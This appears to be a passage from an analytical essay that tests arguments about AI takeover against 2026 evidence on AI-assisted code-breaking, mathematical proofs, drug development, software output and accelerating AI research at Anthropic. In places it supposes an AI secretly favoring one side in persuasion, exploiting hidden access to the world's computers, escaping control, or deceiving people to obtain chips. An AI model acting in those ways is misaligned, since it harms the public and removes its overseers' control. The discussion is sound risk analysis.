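HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, considers this good news because the review process is supposed to catch such flaws. He is right about HAWK, which nobody had deployed yet, but withdrawing a scheme that millions of machines already used would have taken much longer.

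The second attack was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and didn't threaten the full version. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that one of the July results was correct. Human checking was therefore the slow step, although a criminal could check a practical attack by trying it. The outlet also describes a test of 191 code-breaking tasks, on which five models each broke between 6 and 12 of the full-strength schemes and between 65 and 86 percent of the easier ones.

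### Larger numbers and older keys

RSA, an older encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit challenge number with the help of the company's coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

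The AI adapted existing software rather than discovering a new method, and it needed a lot of hardware. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026) puts the computation at ten days and about 30 years of chip time, which implies roughly 1,100 chips running at once. By the standard formula for the best publicly known method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. An organization with 10,000 such chips could do it in about a month, which fits Weis's warning that many owners of large data centers could now break keys of that length. A 2,048-bit number remains infeasible because it takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. This illustrates the economists' bottleneck, since better software helps, but without a new method the number of chips soon limits what an attacker can do.

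But AI can also find new mathematics. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

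The companies had told the US government first. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged the operators of national security systems to switch to the new standards faster (gHale, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). US, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies made similar appeals (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are now aiming to switch their own systems by the first half of 2027, though they had planned to finish several years from now.

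AI has also begun to look for weaknesses in the new standards. In November Anthropic showed outside cryptographers an attack on some of the mathematical problems behind them. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the cryptographers say the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. They expect the attack to improve but still recommend switching to the new standards, and they advise engineers to build systems that can change encryption schemes quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this flexibility as the real measure of readiness.

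### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that PHP had contained two serious flaws for more than a decade. Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif developed working attacks with some help from AI and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

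The foundation released emergency fixes on October 21, but word had leaked early. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to October 17 and describes "mass activity" soon after the fixes came out. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attackers had successfully broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by October 26, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Many servers still run outdated versions of PHP, so some may yet be broken into.

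Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. As with the Y2K bug, we can't tell from a quiet outcome alone whether the danger was small or the repairs worked. Another case from 2026 suggests that speed mattered. Attackers were exploiting a serious flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, about 90 minutes after WordPress released a fix on July 17 (UT Austin RSOC, *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, 2026).

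### When both sides have similar AI

Barak and Edelman expected people facing a hostile AI to have AI of their own. In persuasion, that could cancel much of the hostile AI's advantage, since opposing campaigns can use the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues note that influence might then pass to the model's supplier, who can decide which positions it will argue for. An AI that secretly favored one side could make that choice itself, without its supplier's knowledge.

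In hacking, an advantage lasts until defenders find and repair the flaw. If one project discovered a flaw three months before anyone else, and owners then took six months to replace the affected systems, the project could use the flaw for nine months. A faster AI would help both attackers and defenders find flaws sooner, but it wouldn't by itself speed up the replacement. Brooks expects old equipment to frustrate an AI trying to take over the economy, but old equipment also gives hackers more time to use a flaw. Replacing a cipher doesn't protect messages that someone copied before the change and can decode later.

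Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a lead over the nearest rival may be short. They are keeping the exact dates secret, so we can't tell how short. However, both used unreleased models, so most of the people who would have to defend against an attack using these weaknesses did not have AI as good as the models that found them.

All these cases also became public because the people who found the flaws reported them. Someone who wanted to exploit a flaw would have kept it secret, so the record may overstate defenders' success. But using a secret advantage risks revealing it. In the Second World War, the Allies sometimes sent a plane to be seen over a convoy they had located from decoded messages, so that the enemy wouldn't suspect the codes and change them. An AI with a secret way into the world's computers would risk losing that access each time it used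 it, and it could not take control of a country without using it in ways that people would notice.

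## Evidence on AI research and economic output

Someone who finds a flaw in a cipher can often confirm it using only a computer. Critics expect external constraints to limit an AI more in Bostrom's other three superpowers: technology research, economic productivity and intelligence amplification. These constraints vary by task. A mathematician mostly needs to think, but a drug developer has to wait to see how patients respond, and a software company needs people who want its programs.

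### A proof nobody had read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what you would expect if each number *x* had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The error never gets much larger than the square root of *n*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000.

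Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main library, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. They had confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code runs without errors, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Two of those checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

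Aaronson predicted that mathematicians would need years to explain the ideas to themselves, because people work "only at biological speeds". Five days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed every check. It is still very hard to follow. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language.

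Slow human reading therefore delayed people's understanding of the result, but not the result itself. This counts against critics who expect every kind of research to keep needing people, since an AI could use a theorem that no person has understood. But mathematics is unusual in having an automatic check that can settle whether a proof is correct in hours.

Chollet argued that no single agent gets much further with a problem than civilization has. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis refutes this more thoroughly than a Go program could, because civilization had worked on the problem for over 160 years. The proof also shows how much an AI depends on earlier human work. Leo Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a number theorist told *Quanta* the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

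Commentators disagree about how much credit the AI deserves. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the AI for months. He thinks current AI couldn't have done it alone. He may be right about this proof, but in October OpenAI had released more than 370 mathematical results, and Torres reports that most of them came from a single prompt. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for much of her career. When Aaronson (2026) described the release in *The Mathocalypse*, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

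In his review of Bostrom's book, Davis used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a pointless goal that an AI might pursue. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, can solve it, and now a real machine can too. Nobody has reported that Claude tried to take anything over while working on the proof, but that could be because of its aims or safeguards rather than a lack of ability. We can't tell from the proof alone whether skill at mathematics brings skill at escaping, as Bostrom's third premise would lead us to expect.

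### Three days on a quantum problem

Alpöge's work took months, but a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) reports a faster result on another famous problem. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company says its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of a run. The conjecture, which had been open since 2008, concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data while looking at the data far fewer times than an ordinary computer.

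After *T* looks, a quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the bits it is reading. An ordinary computer can imitate it by estimating that polynomial from a few well-chosen bits. PSI gives a small example with four bits, each 0 or 1:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a bit is the change in *f* when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is only 0.01, and that of *x*₁ or *x*₂ is 0.02. The ordinary computer should therefore read *x*₄ first. According to the conjecture, unless the value of a polynomial of this kind hardly varies, the polynomial always has a fairly influential bit, however many bits there are. If so, the ordinary computer can keep reading influential bits until the value is almost settled, without needing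 exponentially more looks than the quantum computer did.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) is pleased that his conjecture was true but disappointed that people didn't prove it first. He thinks they probably would have, given some more years. But he says the theorem won't change how anyone builds quantum computers. It rules out a kind of speedup that most experts didn't believe in anyway.

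### What a theorem is worth

These results support MIRI's claim that fast thinking can produce much intellectual progress. They also show that little of that progress may lead to practical benefits. A reader of Aaronson's post on the Riemann hypothesis complained that the proof "ain't going to pay the bills" and asked for disease treatments and a workable fusion reactor instead.

Some theorems limit what greater intelligence can achieve. In a blog post of November 25, Aaronson (2026) discusses OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices. Doubling the width and height of two matrices makes multiplying them eight times as much work with the method that students learn, and about 4.8 times as much with the best possible method, if the matrices are large enough.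 No one, however intelligent, can find a method whose work grows more slowly than this as matrices get larger. The theorem rules out one way an AI might make itself faster without limit, but it leaves others open, including better chips and networks that need fewer multiplications.

The Association for Human Mathematics warns in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI companies now hold scientific power, which enables other kinds of power. The group doesn't explain how a fact about prime numbers would give anyone power, and the attacks on ciphers are a better example of mathematics giving power. But it agrees with Patel that the power goes to the companies that own the AI systems.

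Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion in a statement that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He says the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test," including building better AI. He compares the announcement to a company revealing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which isn't yet weapons-grade but could soon be. Kelly could accept much of this, because his complaint about thinkism was that tests in biology take months or years, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how long the tests take. On this reading, they disagree mainly about how many of the steps an AI would need to take control can be tested quickly.

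### Proteins, a drug and 153 novices

In a 2008 essay, Kelly quoted a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding, and he treated it as a fantasy. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over about half a century. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

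Both sides can cite this result. Kelly can say that the program would have learned nothing without decades of laboratory work. Defenders can say that the measurements contained far more knowledge than anyone had extracted from them, enough for more than a thousand predictions per measured structure. That supports Anissimov's view that better thinkers can do more with the same data.

Neither side should generalize too quickly from protein structure prediction. Scientists had spent decades putting protein structures into one public database in a standard format, and no comparable collection exists for most questions in biology, such as how cells age. Predicting a protein's shape is also only part of Yudkowsky's DNA scenario, and nobody has yet built the self-assembling machine it describes.

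Drug development depends even more on the outside world. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI, in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that normally comes before approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A faster computer might find the next molecule sooner, but it won't speed up the changes in patients' lungs that a trial has to measure.

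This is an almost perfect example of Kelly's argument. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because an AI developing a weapon could skip the safety tests, though it would still have to find out whether the weapon worked.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In their randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

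### From code to software that people use

Software should be one of the easiest products for AI to make more of, since it needs no factory and copies cost almost nothing. Two 2026 studies measured how programmers' output changed, one at a stage closer to the customer than the other.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later undid did not rise. If the extra code had been full of serious errors, the firm would probably have had to undo more of it, so this is good evidence against the idea that AI only produces more rubbish.

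The study doesn't show that the firm produced twice as much value. Developers told to double their number of changes can do so partly by splitting one large change into two small ones. A change can also stay in the code because it does no harm, even if nobody needed it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but raised releases, the finished versions that users can install, by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180 percent increase in coding activity, each release would take more than twice as much of it as before. People still have to decide what to build, fit the pieces together, test them and persuade others to use the result.

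Economists who stress scarce inputs can reasonably cite these figures as support. Under the bottleneck model, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on both inputs, a 180 percent rise in one input would raise output by 47 percent, somewhat more than Demirer and colleagues found for releases. However, they did not set out to test that model, and "up to 180 percent" is the largest effect they found, not a typical one. Releases also vary so much in value that one could be worth more than a hundred others.

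Both studies describe companies that had mostly kept their old way of working and given AI to their programmers. Defenders like Karnofsky expect AI to do the other jobs as well, including reviewing code and planning products. If it did, the gap between coding and releases might close. The gap between releases and downloads would be harder to close, because people have limited time for new software. That limits an AI trying to get rich by selling programs, but it matters much less for one that writes software for its own use.

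None of this approaches Bostrom's economic productivity superpower. A 30 percent rise in software releases is a large gain for the industry, but it is far from world-changing, because Jones and Tonetti put software's share of the American economy at 2 percent.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

AI research needs no patients or customers, because most of its experiments run on computers. It is also where Bostrom needs rapid progress most.

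METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic.

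The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | How many times faster than before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
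| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The figure across all developers is lower, and METR offers two explanations. Scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. METR also guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

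METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would also object to the phrase "twice as fast", because it assumes that a point on the index means as much for a strong model as for a weak one, and they think any such scale is arbitrary. Their objection makes the factor of two less reliable, though it doesn't undermine the improvement itself.

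Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This bears on Hanson's argument that one project can't pull far ahead. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use what it knows, which supports his view that innovations spread. But he also expected secrecy to be costly for a small project, and Anthropic can sell access to its models while hiding how it makes them.

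METR's finding is evidence against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems progress at a roughly linear pace, at least over one year. Lorica says METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. He thinks this puts AI progress several months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

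### Whether the acceleration will compound

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was more cautious about the earlier models of mid-July. It thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what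 it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The speed of compounding depends on how much progress each further doubling of the pace of research needs. Suppose AI has taken a year to produce the first doubling. If each further doubling needs the same amount of progress as the first, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the pace becomes infinite in theory within twelve months of the first doubling. If each needs twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes a year. If each needs four times as much, the second takes two years and the third takes four.

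The first case is Bostrom's intelligence explosion, and the last is close to what Thorstad expects when he says that good ideas become harder to find. METR has shown that AI can speed up AI research, which makes Bostrom's account more credible than it was in 2014. But one doubling is consistent with all three cases, and it would take at least another to start telling them apart.

Even the first case concerns abilities on tests, and nothing METR found meets Bostrom's civilization-wide standard for intelligence amplification. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers, working with their AI, moved at about twice the company's earlier pace. Rival companies also had strong models to help them.

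### Ideas and the chips to test them

AI researchers still have to wait for computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit for this reason. Researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, and computers run the tests. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

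(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D computing)^0.45

If AI doubles research labor, which includes work by both people and AI, and the company's computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.46. To double the pace of progress through labor alone, AI would have to multiply research labor by about 3.5. But a company whose researchers have twice as many ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing to test them. If both labor and computing double, the pace of progress doubles, and the added computing accounts for nearly half of the speedup. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic is below 50 percent.

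METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli means the computing power researchers use to try out ideas, so the two claims are compatible. He also accepts that AI prompted the company to buy the extra computing power, so whether the gain counts as the AI's or the chips' depends partly on how we assign credit.

What would happen if nobody supplied extra chips matters more for the takeover argument. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1, so adding research labor can speed up progress without limit, and a thousandfold increase would make progress about 45 times as fast with the same computers. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, progress would be only 2.2 times as fast. Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact equation, but a forecast for an AI that can't get new hardware depends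 almost entirely on it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give computing an even larger role. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, as did the computing power that went into AI. In their model, investment in computing also produces better algorithms, and task length grows in proportion to computing, so slower growth in computing would also slow AI progress.

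Critics can't cite this as proof that hardware will prevent an intelligence explosion, because the model is built on the assumption that software alone can't cause one. METR's later finding also fits the model poorly, since Anthropic's scores accelerated more than its training compute could explain. But index scores and task lengths are different measures, and faster growth in compute used for experiments might explain some of the extra acceleration.

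If chips set the pace, people can slow the process down. Tadepalli thinks his result favors regulations that restrict how much computing power companies use for research. An AI that needed more chips to improve itself would have to get them from people, as Pinker said. But it wouldn't need to deceive anyone if its owner was already eager to buy them.
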